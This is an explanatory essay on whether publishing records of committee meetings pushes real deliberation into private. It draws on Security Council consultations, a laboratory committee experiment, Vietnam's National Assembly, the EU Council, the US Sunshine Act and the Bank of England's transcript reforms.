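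One objection to secrecy is that it helps the permanent members. Half of the ten elected members leave every year, so without official records the Council relies on the permanent five to remember past negotiations. *Statement by Shamala Kandiah Thompson, Executive Director, Security Council Report* (2025), a speech to the Council that November, gives an example from 2016. Members used straw polls, or informal votes on the candidates, to help choose a Secretary-General, and they circulated unpublished papers on how to run the polls. The permanent members probably still have these papers, but the elected members, who would hold the presidency for most of the 2026 selection, probably do not.

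Exclusion also hurts small countries most. When Reid wrote, 170 of the UN's 185 members were outside the Council, and their diplomats waited in a lounge by the Consultations Room to ask what had happened. They heard conflicting accounts, and the Council president sometimes gave them his or her own government's views instead of the Council's. At the time, 131 missions had fewer than ten diplomats, and as a result many could not spare anyone to wait.

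A country under discussion may have even more at stake. After assassins killed Haiti's president in July 2021, the Council met in private, and the neighbouring Dominican Republic wrote to express its "most profound disagreement" with that decision. According to Security Council Report's *Security Council Working Methods in Hard Times* (2023), the Dominican Republic attached its position on Haiti to the letter. The Caribbean Community, a regional bloc, also sent a letter, attaching the speech it would have given.

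These governments wanted to take part in the meeting, but Myanmar's representative told the General Assembly in 2026 that private meetings on Myanmar hid the situation there from the public. The Council could satisfy the Dominican Republic by inviting it to a private formal meeting, but that would not address Myanmar's complaint.

### Reforms since 1993

The Council began to change its working methods in June 1993, under strong pressure from other UN members. It agreed to announce its daily programme in the UN Journal and set up an informal working group on its procedures. Security Council Report's *Security Council Working Methods* (2018) found no document establishing the group, whose meetings leave no public records. In December 1994, on France's initiative, the Council held its first open debate on working methods and promised to meet in public more often. It did not hold another debate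 on working methods until 2008.

Reid thought the promise had failed, because formal meetings fell more than consultations after 1994. She attributed the drop mainly to the withdrawal of peacekeepers from the former Yugoslavia. Her comparison starts from 1994, the year with the estimated figure, and stops before a large increase in formal meetings. By 2006 the Council was holding more than twice as many as in 1997.

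Some of the new public channels lost their value after members set them up. The United Kingdom said that in October 1994 it gave the first briefing by a Council president to non-members after closed talks. These briefings became routine and then disappeared, partly because non-members found them too bland, according to Security Council Report. In 2001 members began holding end-of-presidency sessions to review the month's work, some of them in public. They held 13 in five years, but ambassadors began to skip them and the permanent members thought they had lost substance. Greenspan had predicted something similar for the FOMC. But a president who speaks for 15 governments has to avoid offending any of them, so the presidents' briefings might have been bland whoever was listening.

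The pressure returned in 2005, when a summit of world leaders asked the Council to be more transparent and involve other states more. Five small countries (Costa Rica, Jordan, Liechtenstein, Singapore and Switzerland) then drafted a General Assembly resolution on the Council's methods, but it never came to a vote. In July 2006 the working group, led by the Japanese ambassador Kenzo Oshima, collected the Council's agreed practices in a single document, Note 507. The Council issued new versions in 2010, 2017 and 2024 under the same number so that people could find them.

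Note 507 is a non-binding guide to the Council's practice, and much of it describes what members intend to do. The Provisional Rules have not changed since 1982, and no version of the note has given consultations an official record. The number of formal meetings also began to grow before the note, with the 2006 total well above that of 2004. The note has probably done more to help newly elected members learn how the Council works than to make its negotiations public.

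### New formats and the video meetings of 2020

Members have also invented new kinds of meeting when the existing ones left somebody out. In 1992 a Bosnian Croat priest wanted to tell the Council about the war in his country, but no format allowed someone outside the UN to brief members confidentially. This led to the Arria-formula meeting, which individual members organise and the Council president does not chair. In 2008 members created the informal interactive dialogue so that they could discuss the International Criminal Court's case against Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, with the African Union and the League of Arab States. In 2009 they used it to discuss Sri Lanka, which was not on their agenda. Kandiah Thompson also described "sofa talks", which had no formal agenda. Members held them regularly in 2018 and 2019 to rebuild trust after their disputes over Syria, but have rarely held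 them since.

When the pandemic closed UN headquarters to most staff in March 2020, Council members began meeting by video, first in private and then with public webcasts. They could not agree whether these were formal meetings, so they compromised by working "in the spirit" of the Provisional Rules, treating the video meetings as less than formal and voting on resolutions in writing.

This compromise unexpectedly made secrecy easier. Video meetings had no official verbatim records, although anyone could watch the open ones. Members also could not hold procedural votes, which cannot be vetoed. In a formal setting, nine members can use such a vote to insist on a public meeting. On video, members had to agree on the format by consensus, so one objection could keep a subject private.

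Members first discussed the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, in November 2020, but only in closed sessions. They held their first open briefing on it in July 2021, after in-person meetings had resumed. Security Council Report suggests that the loss of procedural votes may have contributed to the delay, but adds that a vote might have failed anyway because the Council's African members opposed a public discussion. The episode suggests that secrecy depends partly on how many members must agree to meet in public.

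### Did the public record push members out of the chamber?

The most direct evidence that publicity matters comes from diplomats' statements about their own choices. In 1991 a British representative supported a private formal meeting on Iraq and Kuwait so that members could consider events "away from the glare of immediate publicity", as Sievers and Daws report. In the 2026 debate, Russia accused some members of staging propaganda shows in open meetings while discussing subjects sensitive for them in private. France complained, without naming anyone, about propaganda meetings and outlandish briefers. Russia and France had an interest in blaming their rivals, but the behaviour they describe matches the posturing economists expect from representatives whose own side is watching.

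Security Council Report's history, however, places the shift of negotiations out of the chamber in the early 1990s, when nothing about the record had changed. If a published record were enough to cause that shift, members should have been doing most of their business in private in the 1950s, though the missing counts make this hard to check.

The permanent members' relations had changed with the end of the Cold War. Governments that do not intend to compromise lose little by having the public watch, so Cold War delegates could safely repeat their positions in the chamber. Once they wanted agreements, they had concessions to hide. If this is why they moved to closed consultations, the public record and the end of the Cold War explain the move only together. But the same thing would have happened if the record played no part and members simply had more to negotiate.

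The number of closed consultations seems to depend more on how much the Council has to decide than on any growing wish for secrecy. Members held about 2.7 consultations for every resolution they adopted in 1993 and about 2.6 in 2025, when they adopted 44 resolutions. But two years can't establish a rule, and members also use consultations to hear briefings.

Two other features of the Council would encourage private talks even if nobody recorded its public meetings. The voting rule gives sponsors reason to sound out the other members before a vote. Ambassadors also speak for their governments and usually have to consult their capitals before accepting a new proposal, which is easier during a series of informal sessions than in a formal meeting that ends in a vote.

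None of this explains why members consult informally instead of holding private formal meetings, whose records stay unpublished. Those meetings would also let governments avoid an audience, but members seldom hold them. They held eight in 2010 on subjects such as Sudan, Somalia and Iran's nuclear programme, but none on a particular country between 2014 and the meeting on Syria's chemical weapons in November 2019.

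The Security Council may negotiate in closed consultations because no record is kept, since even an unpublished transcript would let a rival check what someone said. But consultations also exclude the country under discussion. Informal interactive dialogues are also unrecorded but are open to invited outsiders, so comparing the two formats can help show which feature matters more. Members held 115 consultations and 8 dialogues in 2025, so the missing record is probably not the main attraction, and members seem to value having only themselves in the room. The comparison is rough, because members call a dialogue when they want to hear from an outsider, which may not happen often.

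Other episodes also suggest that who is in the room affects candour even when no record will be published. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, Secretary-General from 1992, soon stopped attending most consultations and sent a representative, Chinmaya Gharekhan, instead. Gharekhan later wrote that members took offence at first but came to accept the arrangement, perhaps because they could speak more bluntly without the Secretary-General there. Members' 2010 complaint about too many UN staff in the room was similar.

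Reid's *Informal Consultations* offers the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Consultations became easier to follow in the 1990s, with agendas in the UN Journal and briefings for diplomats outside the room, and she reports a widespread view that real decisions then moved to smaller groups. She warned that more openness would push members further into what she calls "informal informals". The theory of pre-meetings predicts this pattern. But the reforms published only schedules and summaries, which would have exposed little of what an individual member said. They also came during the Council's busiest years, when members had obvious practical reasons to meet in small groups. The evidence for the move comes from what diplomats said, and nobody counted how often the smaller groups met.

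### Scripts behind closed doors

Consultations may no longer offer the frank exchange that members say they need. In her November 2025 speech, Kandiah Thompson said critics had long complained that members mostly repeat their public positions there in scripted statements. Nobody outside the UN can check this by counting questions and prepared speeches, as researchers could with FOMC transcripts.

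If the complaint is accurate, it weakens the idea that publication makes people read from scripts. FOMC members began writing out their remarks when they expected people to read the transcripts, but Council members apparently write theirs out even though no record of the meeting is kept.

One possible reason is that consultations are less private than they look. Attendees tell others what happened, and Sievers and Daws mention that some of these accounts misquote the speakers. Kandiah Thompson told the August debate that members could not agree in 2026 to publish the results of their straw polls for the next Secretary-General, but that the results circulated quickly anyway. An ambassador who expects a leak has as much reason to be guarded as in a recorded meeting, and perhaps more, because no official text exists to correct a misquotation.

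Another reason, unrelated to publicity, is that ambassadors act on instructions from their capitals. An ambassador who brings an approved statement to the chamber in the morning may have no authority to say anything different in the afternoon. There is also little time for an exchange when 15 delegations each expect a turn to speak.

The UN could help researchers choose between these explanations by opening old minutes of consultations to historians. Reid notes that UN staff keep confidential minutes, so a record may exist for the years before and after the 1993 reforms. Historians could use it to see whether members began to read statements when consultations became more visible or had always done so. The minutes would be less detailed than the FOMC's transcripts, but they might show who responded to whom.

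### Penholders and the permanent members

Much of the drafting now takes place before all 15 members meet. For each subject, one or more states act as penholder, writing the first draft of a resolution and leading the negotiations on it. Most penholders for resolutions on particular countries are permanent members, according to Kandiah Thompson. Russia said in the United Nations debate in 2026 that only three delegations, evidently France, the United Kingdom and the United States, hold the pen on most issues, and that they negotiate under artificial time pressure.

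Russia has long opposed these three governments on many subjects, but the elected members made a similar point. Liberia's representative, speaking for all ten, asked for elected members to take part in drafting from the start and to have equal access to documents. South Korea, which had served on the Council in 2024 and 2025, said that affected states should be able to comment early instead of reacting to a largely final text. Germany wanted permanent and elected members to write more drafts jointly. These governments would probably not ask to join the work earlier if members settled the text in consultations.

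These talks also seem to have grown. Security Council Report found that in 2025 meetings fell while intense informal negotiations behind closed doors increased, and the United Nations (2026) confirms that members held fewer meetings and consultations than in 2024. The UN's yearly totals cover formal meetings, consultations and interactive dialogues, but not conversations between missions, so they can't be used to measure the increase. The fall in consultations could mean that members bargained less or that they bargained elsewhere.

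Small groups are not new. Reid described two kinds in 1999. A Group of Friends consists of states with an interest in a particular country. These groups often met before the full Council discussed that country, or even at the same time. A Contact Group also helps carry out decisions. In 1998 the Contact Group on Yugoslavia, which included several permanent members as well as Germany and Italy, drew up detailed demands that the envoy Richard Holbrooke took to the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević. The demands rested on a vaguely worded Council resolution, so the group was deciding what the resolution meant in practice.

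In 1984 a diplomat compared official meetings to theatre, with a script that members had written beforehand in informal consultations. Diplomats have used that term loosely, and Reid defines it as any gathering of two or more members outside the chamber, so the diplomat may have been thinking of a few colleagues at somebody's mission rather than the full Council in the Consultations Room. There is fairly good evidence that penholders and small groups now do most of the drafting, but little evidence that all 15 members ever did it together.

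## Do experiments and other institutions show the same effects?

The histories of the Fed and the Security Council can't show how much publicity alone changed their members' behaviour. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, the economists Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes point out that Meade and Stasavage used the same FOMC data as Swank and colleagues to support a different theory. In an experiment, researchers can change who has an audience while keeping the task the same, and so separate publicity from other causes.

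### Committees in a laboratory

In May 2013 Fehrler and Hughes put 132 students in Zurich into groups of two voters and an observer. A coin toss assigned each group one of two jars. The blue jar held 11 blue balls and 9 red ones, and the red jar held the reverse. The voters had to decide which jar their group had, and each of them saw one ball. About a quarter of voters were well informed, and their ball always matched the jar's colour. The others saw a ball drawn at random from the jar, which matched 55% of the time. Voters knew which kind they were, but the observer did not.

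Each voter sent the other a message that either gave the colour of the ball or left it unspecified. The two then chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The group's decision was blue unless both voted for red. Afterwards the observer learned which jar it had been and estimated how likely each voter was to be well informed. Voters' pay depended only on that estimate, so they had a financial incentive to protect their reputation but none to reach the correct decision.

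Students played 20 rounds in groups that changed every round, and what the observer could see varied by session. In secret committees, the observer saw only the group's decision. When votes were public, the observer also saw how each member voted. In fully public committees, the observer could also read the messages and the chat.

The model behind the experiment predicts that voters in a secret committee will pool everything they know. They can then go wrong only if neither is well informed, which happens 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75), and in those cases they are wrong 45% of the time. About 25% of their decisions should therefore be wrong, whichever jar it is. In a fully public committee, voters should stick to the colour of their own ball to avoid looking poorly informed, and each vote is then right 66% of the time. When the jar is red, the group decides correctly only if both votes are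 right, so it should fail 56% of the time. When the jar is blue, the group fails only if both votes are wrong, which should happen 11% of the time.

The table shows what the students did.

| Measure | Secret | Public votes | Fully public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions when the jar was red | 25.8% | 46.1% | 50.7% |
| Wrong decisions when the jar was blue | 28.3% | 15.5% | 15.8% |
| Wrong decisions overall | 27.0% | 30.8% | 33.3% |
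| Poorly informed voters who misreported or withheld their ball's colour | 2.5% | 6.8% | 18.8% |
| Well-informed voters who did so | 0% | 24.0% | 2.1% |
| Voters who told their partner how well informed they were | 91.5% | 89.0% | 49.5% |
| Claims to be well informed that were false | 0.7% | 7.8% | 51.4% |

Full publicity made voters much less open about how much they knew. Only half told their partner, and about half of those who claimed to be well informed were lying. Most still reported the colour of their ball honestly, as the model predicted.

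Fully public committees made about twice as many mistakes as secret ones when the jar was red, and about half as many when it was blue. Red needed two votes, so a group whose members held to their positions ended up with blue, the default. Fehrler and Hughes conclude that transparency leads to more mistakes overall. But the overall error rates, 27.0% and 33.3%, have standard errors of 3.1 and 3.5 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the gap. The evidence is stronger that public committees kept to the default, which helps when the default is right. People who fear an unjustified change more than a missed opportunity might reasonably prefer a public committee.

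Voters were also less willing to change their minds in public. In secret committees, every poorly informed voter gave way to a partner who claimed to be well informed and had seen the other colour. In fully public committees only 47% did, although the model predicted that none would. Some of those who held out may have doubted their partner's claim, since half of such claims were false. The rest may have feared looking inconsistent, but in these cases observers rated voters who switched about four points lower out of 100. Chance could explain that difference.

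### Private discussion with public votes

The committees with public votes resemble the FOMC before 1993, when the Fed published members' votes and most members thought their discussions were private. Fehrler and Hughes also use them to represent a public committee whose members first hold a secret pre-meeting. Fehrler and Hughes's model predicted that these committees would decide as well as secret ones, because members could speak freely to each other, but they made almost the same mistakes as the fully public committees.

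The well-informed voters were mainly responsible. Nearly a quarter of them misled their partner about the colour of their ball or kept it to themselves. If poorly informed voters vote wrongly more often, a correct vote becomes better evidence of ability, so well-informed voters as a group gain by withholding what they know. Swank and colleagues assumed that members tell each other the truth in a pre-meeting, which is reasonable if nobody knows their own ability. The students knew theirs, and some competed with their partners. Officials confident in their own judgement might do the same, in which case meeting privately would not guarantee a frank discussion.

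The most relevant comparison for the FOMC is between public votes and full publicity, since its members faced roughly that change in 1993. In the laboratory, the overall error rate was 30.8% with public votes and 33.3% with full publicity, a difference well within chance, but full publicity nearly halved the share of voters who said how well informed they were. Transcripts could therefore have greatly changed the FOMC's discussions without much changing its decisions.

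The experiment can't show whether people would look for a side channel, because the researchers decided which conversations were private. The private chat was also followed directly by a vote, whereas FOMC members who had met beforehand still had to hold a recorded discussion. According to Fehrler and Hughes, an earlier experiment by Goeree and Yariv (2011) found that committee members who could talk freely before voting shared all their information, even when they had a clear reason to hide it. Free discussion did not lead voters to share everything when their pay depended on an observer who read what they said.

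The students' pay probably exaggerated the effect of an audience. FOMC members care about getting interest rates right as well as about their reputations, so they have a reason to be honest with each other that the students lacked. On the other hand, the students were among strangers for about two hours, while an official's reputation can affect an entire career.

### Publicity for delegates in Vietnam

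Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, tested the effects of publicity on real politicians in a randomised experiment. With VietnamNet, Vietnam's best-known online newspaper, they created web pages for 144 randomly chosen delegates to the country's National Assembly. Each page showed the delegate's contributions to debates, questions to ministers and a scorecard, and was updated in real time throughout one session. The study covered 463 delegates in all, comparing those who had a page with those who did not.

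In Vietnam, a one-party state, delegates speak in two settings that carry different risks. In debates on bills, they comment on details of a draft, which seldom embarrasses anyone. In query sessions, which take up two days near the end of each month-long session, they question ministers directly. One transport minister had to resign after failing to defend his part in a corruption scandal. About 70% of delegates do not speak in query sessions.

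Malesky and colleagues argued that an assembly of this kind lets party leaders hear complaints that the public does not hear. Delegates depend on the leadership for their careers, so publicity should make them more careful with ministers but also give them a reason to appear active in debates on bills.

On average, the pages had no detectable effect on how delegates performed. The results were different in provinces where more people had internet subscriptions and could easily read the pages. At a subscription rate of about 8%, the level in the country's two largest cities, delegates with pages asked significantly fewer questions than those without, and their direct criticism of ministers was more than 12% lower.

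Random selection makes the average result trustworthy. The finding for well-connected provinces is weaker evidence, because the researchers could randomise the pages but not where delegates came from. Delegates from the big cities may have had other reasons to be sensitive to attention, such as closer ties to the ministries. Malesky and colleagues call these later findings more speculative.

The experiment also tested a smaller change than publishing a meeting that its members had believed was private. Anderson's *Sunshine works*, a World Bank comment that disputes the study's conclusion, describes the pages as an additional spotlight on the chosen delegates, so the experiment measured the effect of extra attention on a politician.

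Delegates with pages were also 10% less likely to win re-election in 2011. The leadership, rather than voters, seems to have been responsible, since it was less likely to renominate these delegates and more likely to put them in districts that were harder to win. The delegates' caution may therefore have been a sensible response to leaders who appeared to penalise exposure.

Publicity may have the opposite effect where voters choose among competing parties. Malesky and colleagues cite a pilot study in Uganda by Humphreys and Weinstein, who gave randomly chosen members of parliament a public scorecard. Those members were 50% more likely to take part in later sessions. Unlike the Vietnamese delegates, who had to avoid embarrassing the party, they had to impress voters.

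The Vietnamese experiment is evidence that publicity can silence people in public, but it doesn't show whether their criticism went elsewhere. A delegate who stopped criticising a minister in the query session might have taken the complaint to the minister privately or dropped it, and the number of questions would be the same either way.

### The EU Council of Ministers

In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the member governments negotiate and adopt EU laws, in most fields jointly with the European Parliament. Like ambassadors at the UN, they speak for governments whose people may be watching, so Stasavage's theory predicts that they will posture in public and make concessions in private.

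After Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, the EU came under pressure to be less secretive. Regulation 1049/2001 gave the public access to EU documents, while recognising that the institutions also had to be able to make decisions efficiently. Under pressure from the European Parliament, the Council of the EU gradually published more information, including its voting records (Novak 2014, *The surprising effects of transparency on the EU legislative process*). According to *Negotiating with your mouth full*, governments still negotiated largely out of public view until the 2000s, but anyone can now watch ministers' legislative deliberations live.

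People disagree about how secretive the Council of the EU was to begin with. *Does Transparency Make a Difference?*, Stasavage's chapter on the Council's record since 1993, describes critics who rank it among the EU's most secretive institutions and others who insist that the public already has plenty of information. The Council's defenders have long argued, much as Burns and Volcker did about the Fed, that members need room to think aloud. Hillebrandt and Novak (2016) trace this demand for a "space to think" to the Council's tradition of diplomatic negotiation.

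The cameras show only the end of the process. National officials first negotiate a proposal in closed preparatory committees and decide whether ministers need to be involved at all. Often a minister does not know that the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, has made the proposal. When the officials agree, the Council can adopt the law without a real debate among ministers.

This resembles a pre-meeting, but the committees are much older than the rules on openness, and ministers could not negotiate every technical law themselves. To show that publicity moved the debate into the committees, researchers would need evidence that officials settled more of the contested questions after the cameras arrived than before.

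*Transparency has not changed anything!* (2020), an empirical study of how people in the Council applied the rules, reports that they developed working practices that had little to do with the rules and used the rules strategically, for purposes nobody had intended. The article explains this partly as organised hypocrisy, in which an organisation adopts rules to satisfy outsiders and carries on its real work separately. If that is right, the rules did not drive negotiations into private, because the negotiations had never been in the public part of the process.

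Other researchers are more positive about openness. Hagemann and Franchino built a bargaining model in which publishing legislative records helps negotiators who lack information about each other. After examining the Council's legislative activity, they concluded that the feared posturing and failure to compromise had not occurred. LSE's *The trade-off between transparency and efficiency in EU decision making* (2019) similarly argues that openness can sometimes make decisions more efficient.

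These findings are compatible with the 2020 article because the two sides study different things. Laws would continue to pass if openness did no harm, and also if governments struck their bargains where nobody could watch, so measures of legislative output can't be used to distinguish these cases. There is also no equivalent of the FOMC's secret transcripts to show whether ministers spoke differently in the closed sessions of the 1980s. The reforms came one at a time over decades in which the EU grew from 12 members to 28, and a larger membership is itself a reason for more scripted meetings and more work in small groups.

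Campaigners for openness were still dissatisfied in 2024, when Transparency International EU published *The Backroom Legislator*. The Council is therefore reasonable evidence that important negotiations can stay private despite public meetings, but poor evidence that public meetings caused them to move into private.

### American agencies and the Sunshine Act

The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 affected discussion more directly than the Fed's transcripts did, because it opened the meetings themselves. It covers about 50 federal agencies run by boards or commissions, according to the Center for Effective Government, which campaigned for openness. Agencies must give at least a week's notice of a meeting and may close it only under an exemption, such as to protect national security or discuss a lawsuit.

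The Act applies only when enough members to make a decision, usually a majority, deliberate together. Two members of a five-person commission can therefore talk privately about anything. Members can also avoid a meeting by notational voting, in which they exchange documents and vote in writing. A federal appeals court confirmed in 1978 that the Act does not cover this.

Congress knew that open meetings might inhibit discussion among agency members but expected the effect to be small once members had adjusted. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, concluded in *Improvements in the Administration of the Government in the Sunshine Act* (1984) that Congress had been wrong. ACUS found that members had become reluctant to discuss some important matters in open meetings, and that the discussions they did have often brought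 them no closer to agreement. In some agencies, members had turned to one-to-one conversations, memoranda, written votes and messages passed through their staff.

ACUS thought this also shifted power within agencies. Commissioners who argue in the same room have to answer each other's objections. When they deal with each other separately, the chairman and the staff gain influence because they are in touch with everyone.

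Members of the public also complained to ACUS that agencies closed meetings on legal technicalities and that the discussion in open ones was sometimes too thin to follow. The Center for Effective Government adds that some agencies were accused of avoiding the Act by calling their meetings something else, such as staff discussions.

*Government in the Sunshine Act* (Bull, 2014), a later ACUS recommendation, reports that 14 of 32 agencies surveyed said they settled more than 75% of their business by written vote. Officials had many of the same frustrations as in 1984 but said they could generally get their work done. Advocates of openness thought agencies were defeating the purpose of the Act, while the agencies replied that they could not function if they had to decide everything in full meetings.

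The survey shows that many agencies make most of their decisions outside open meetings. This is stronger evidence of where business takes place than exists for the FOMC, the Security Council or the EU Council, but weaker evidence of why. Written voting suits routine matters, so agencies would use it often even without the Act, and the survey has no comparable figure from before 1976. A count of decisions also treats a minor licence the same as a major new rule. The 1984 conclusion rests on a comparison with earlier practice, but ACUS gave no numbers for it.

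The side channels that ACUS described do suggest that the Act was a cause. Members who only disliked having an audience might have met privately as a group, for example over lunch. The Act forbids a majority from discussing business that way, and members instead talked in pairs, communicated through staff and exchanged written documents, all of which the Act allows.

Three-member agencies offer another way to test the Act's effect. Any two members form a majority, so no pair can discuss a case in private. Cato Institute's *How Badly Drafted Sunshine Act Hobbles Federal Agency* gives the example of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which settles disputes over workplace safety citations. Bull notes that vacancies can put larger agencies in the same position. A researcher could compare the share of votes cast in writing at a five-member agency before and after two seats fell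 empty. If the Act pushes members towards written voting, that share should rise once pairs can't talk privately, although losing two colleagues would also change the workload.

Some people agree that open meetings reveal little about how agencies really decide, but they blame the members instead of the law. Government Technology's *Dodging the Sunshine* discusses this view, presented in testimony, that officials should have to deliberate in public because they are doing the public's business. This requirement would be hard to enforce, since a commissioner can attend an open meeting and hardly speak.

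In 1995 an ACUS committee proposed an experiment that might have settled the matter. For five to seven years, members of agencies that volunteered could meet privately if they published a detailed summary within five days. In return, the agencies would stop using written votes for important matters and would hold regular open meetings where members could discuss what had happened in private. The government closed ACUS shortly afterwards, before its full membership could consider the proposal. Bull wrote in 2014 that the reopened ACUS was still interested in the idea, and that the trial should include several agencies because agencies work so differently from one another.

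## Can a committee keep both a public record and a frank discussion?

In 1995 the ACUS committee proposed a trial that would have let commissioners talk privately if they published a summary within days. The trial never took place, but two central banks combine private talk with a public account in other ways. The Fed tapes everything its rate-setters say in their meetings and publishes the transcripts after at least five years. The Bank of England transcribes only the meeting at which its committee decides, and publishes the transcript after eight years. Kevin Warsh, who recommended the main features of the Bank's arrangement in 2014, now chairs the Fed.

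### What a delay can protect

Delaying publication works best against harms that fade with time. A remark about next month's interest rate is useless to traders five years later. A delay also makes it easier for members to change their minds. In his 2014 review, *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, Warsh worried that if transcripts came out while a committee was still raising rates, members would stick to views they had already expressed.

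Ellen Meade, the economist who coded the FOMC's disagreements by hand, spent 25 years on the Fed's staff. In a 2026 interview with Kathleen Hays, *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, she said that the Fed chose its five-year delay in publishing transcripts by asking how long a delay would keep members from fearing publication. She would not shorten it, because she thinks members should not have to worry that somebody will read their words right away or use them in a political dispute.

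However, reputations last longer than five years. Warsh was a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011, so under the five-year rule the transcripts of all his meetings were public by early 2017. Senators considering him for the chair in 2026 could read what he had said during the financial crisis.

Delaying publication does the least for members with long careers ahead of them, who have the strongest career concerns. Suppose members care about their reputation in every remaining year of their career, but give each year 5% less weight than the one before. With a five-year delay, about 65% of the total weight falls after publication for a member with 20 years left, but only 33% for a member with eight years left.

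FOMC members began to speak differently even though they knew nobody outside would read their words for five years. The Committee has never used another delay for its transcripts, so its history can't show whether a ten-year delay would have prevented the change or a one-year delay would have made it worse.

A longer delay lets members speak more freely but makes them harder to hold to account, because a transcript's usefulness for accountability depends on members' concern for their reputation. Warsh favoured a delay of five to ten years partly because many members would still be in office when the transcripts were published, or would still care what people thought of them. But members who expect to care about their reputation in eight years have a reason to be careful about what they say today.

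Later officials can also break a promise to delay publication. Congress forced the Fed to release its old transcripts in 1993, and a future Congress could shorten the delay for meetings that have already taken place, so members can be sure of privacy only if nobody makes a record.

### Inquiry and advocacy

In March 2014 the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee that it taped the meetings of its Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which sets British interest rates, and erased the tapes after publishing the minutes. Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the parliamentary committee, asked why the Bank did not publish transcripts as the Fed did. Mark Carney, the Bank's governor, asked Warsh to review the matter. Warsh remarked that the episode closely resembled Greenspan's encounter with Gonzalez in 1993.

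The MPC had nine members, five from inside the Bank and four outsiders appointed by the finance minister. Members voted as individuals, and about half of all meetings had produced at least one dissenting vote. The governor had been outvoted nine times since 1997, while neither Greenspan nor his successor Ben Bernanke ever voted in the minority at the Fed.

Warsh listened to recordings of MPC meetings and interviewed everyone who had served on the committee since 2007. He described what he heard using the management researchers David Garvin and Michael Roberto's distinction between inquiry and advocacy. In inquiry, people share what they know, test their assumptions and compare several options before settling on one. In advocacy, they have already chosen an option and select evidence to persuade others. Garvin and Roberto concluded that inquiry tends to produce better decisions.

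The MPC met on a Wednesday afternoon and again the next morning. On the first day, Warsh heard members mostly trying to work out what the economic data meant. They proposed explanations, dropped those that failed, and took criticism well. On the second day, they explained in turn which interest rate they wanted and why, sometimes choosing data that supported their position. Most had made up their minds by then and were trying to influence later decisions.

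He therefore recommended that the Bank publish transcripts of the second day after five to ten years and stop recording the first day. To make up for the missing record, the minutes should describe the competing explanations members had discussed on the first day and how much weight they gave to each. The Bank should also release the staff's briefing papers with the transcripts.

Warsh explained his caution with an extreme case, in which the Bank broadcast MPC meetings live. Members might read out bland scripts full of caveats, or attack each other for the cameras. They would probably also meet informally beforehand and form factions. Economists predict these risks for experts and for representatives, and Warsh thought a single committee might suffer from either.

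He chose the length of the delay by considering how long it takes to tell from the economy whether a decision was sound. British business cycles had lasted about six years on average since 1955, and MPC members had served for about five. Financial cycles, the slower swings in credit and asset prices, had lasted about 13 years, but he thought it unnecessary to wait for one to end. Among the central banks he compared, only the Fed and the Bank of Japan published transcripts, the Fed after five years and the Bank of Japan after ten.

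### Warsh's own experience of transcripts

Warsh thought that publishing transcripts had helped make FOMC meetings less lively and more scripted. He also blamed members' deference to the chairman, which would have stifled debate even without a record. He joined the Committee 13 years after members learned of the transcripts, so he could not compare the meetings with earlier ones from experience.

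His evidence on side channels is better. During his five years as a governor he saw "no attempt by FOMC members to avoid the transcripts per se". Two or three members often talked in the hallway, which he thought inevitable when 19 members met in front of about 60 staff. The Board of Governors also met about every two weeks and discussed the economy. By his account, members talked outside the recorded meeting mainly because it was large and their work was continuous, not because it was taped.

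He also doubted Hansen and colleagues' premise that career concerns fade gradually as members gain experience. He thought new members soon settled in, with those who were comfortable disagreeing doing so and the others going along with the majority. If he is right, years of service are a poor measure of how much members worry about their reputation.

### Objections to the two-day design

The MPC's first day is effectively a pre-meeting, since members talk without a transcript before they speak on the record. It avoids the worst fault of the pre-meetings that Swank and colleagues modelled because it includes every member. Outsiders also know that it happens and can read a summary. In the model, members who have met privately present a united front in public, but the MPC's frequent dissents suggest that individual voting makes this less likely.

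The laboratory evidence is less encouraging. In Fehrler and Hughes's experiment, talking privately before a public vote did little to reduce students' mistakes. Unlike MPC members, though, the students had no stake in making the right decision.

Another weakness is that Warsh observed the two days when members expected the Bank to publish neither. Once they know there will be a transcript of the second day, members who still have doubts may raise them only on the first. Warsh thought the risk to the second day's discussion was limited and manageable. But if members respond this way, the transcripts will contain finished arguments and leave out the doubts. The minutes can't fully replace what is lost, because members agree the text line by line.

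The political scientist Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey defended the review on an LSE blog the day it came out, calling it a rare and methodical case for limiting transparency. She has studied FOMC transcripts in detail, and Warsh drew heavily on her work. But she is married to Andrew Bailey, then a deputy governor of the Bank, as Warsh disclosed.

### What the Bank has done since 2014

The Bank of England (2014) published the review and announced its reforms on 11 December 2014. It agreed to release briefing material and transcripts of the meetings at which the MPC decided policy. In its detailed response, the Bank chose an eight-year delay to balance a "safe space" for discussion against accountability, and planned to have the new procedures fully in place from August 2015. Meade confirms that the Bank stopped recording the first day of its meetings. At the Bank's request, Parliament cut the required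 meetings from one a month to eight a year, in an amendment reproduced by Better Regulation.

Eight years is long enough for most members to leave before their words are published. Outside members can serve for at most six years, the governor for eight and deputy governors for ten. In the calculation above, a member with 20 years to go still places just under half of the weight on the years after publication, but a member with eight years to go places none on them. The Bank therefore gave up most of the accountability that depends on members still being in office, but kept the accountability that depends on what people think of them later.

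The Bank of England released its first transcripts, from 2015, on 11 January 2024, according to its *2015 Monetary Policy Committee documentation* (2024). The Independent had reported in 2014 that they would appear in March 2023, but the Bank releases a year's transcripts together, as the Fed does, so the oldest was almost nine years old. The Bank has since released the transcripts for 2016 and 2017, with few redactions.

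These transcripts can't show by themselves whether the reform worked. The Bank routinely erased its earlier tapes, so there are no older transcripts to compare them with. Everyone who speaks in the new transcripts knew the Bank would publish them. There is no recording of the first day, which the reform was meant to protect.

A researcher could run weaker tests, such as comparing the minutes from before and after 2015 or checking whether new members' second-day statements became more like their colleagues'. But the Bank changed its minutes and its calendar at about the same time as it began transcribing, so the effects would be hard to separate.

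### Saying less at the Fed

Warsh, who returned to the Fed in May 2026, has long complained that it talks too much. Hindustan Times' *Kevin Warsh Wants the Fed to Stop Explaining Everything* quotes his advice, "More thinking, less talking." He believes markets fixate on the Fed's forecasts and that publishing them makes it harder for the Committee to change course.

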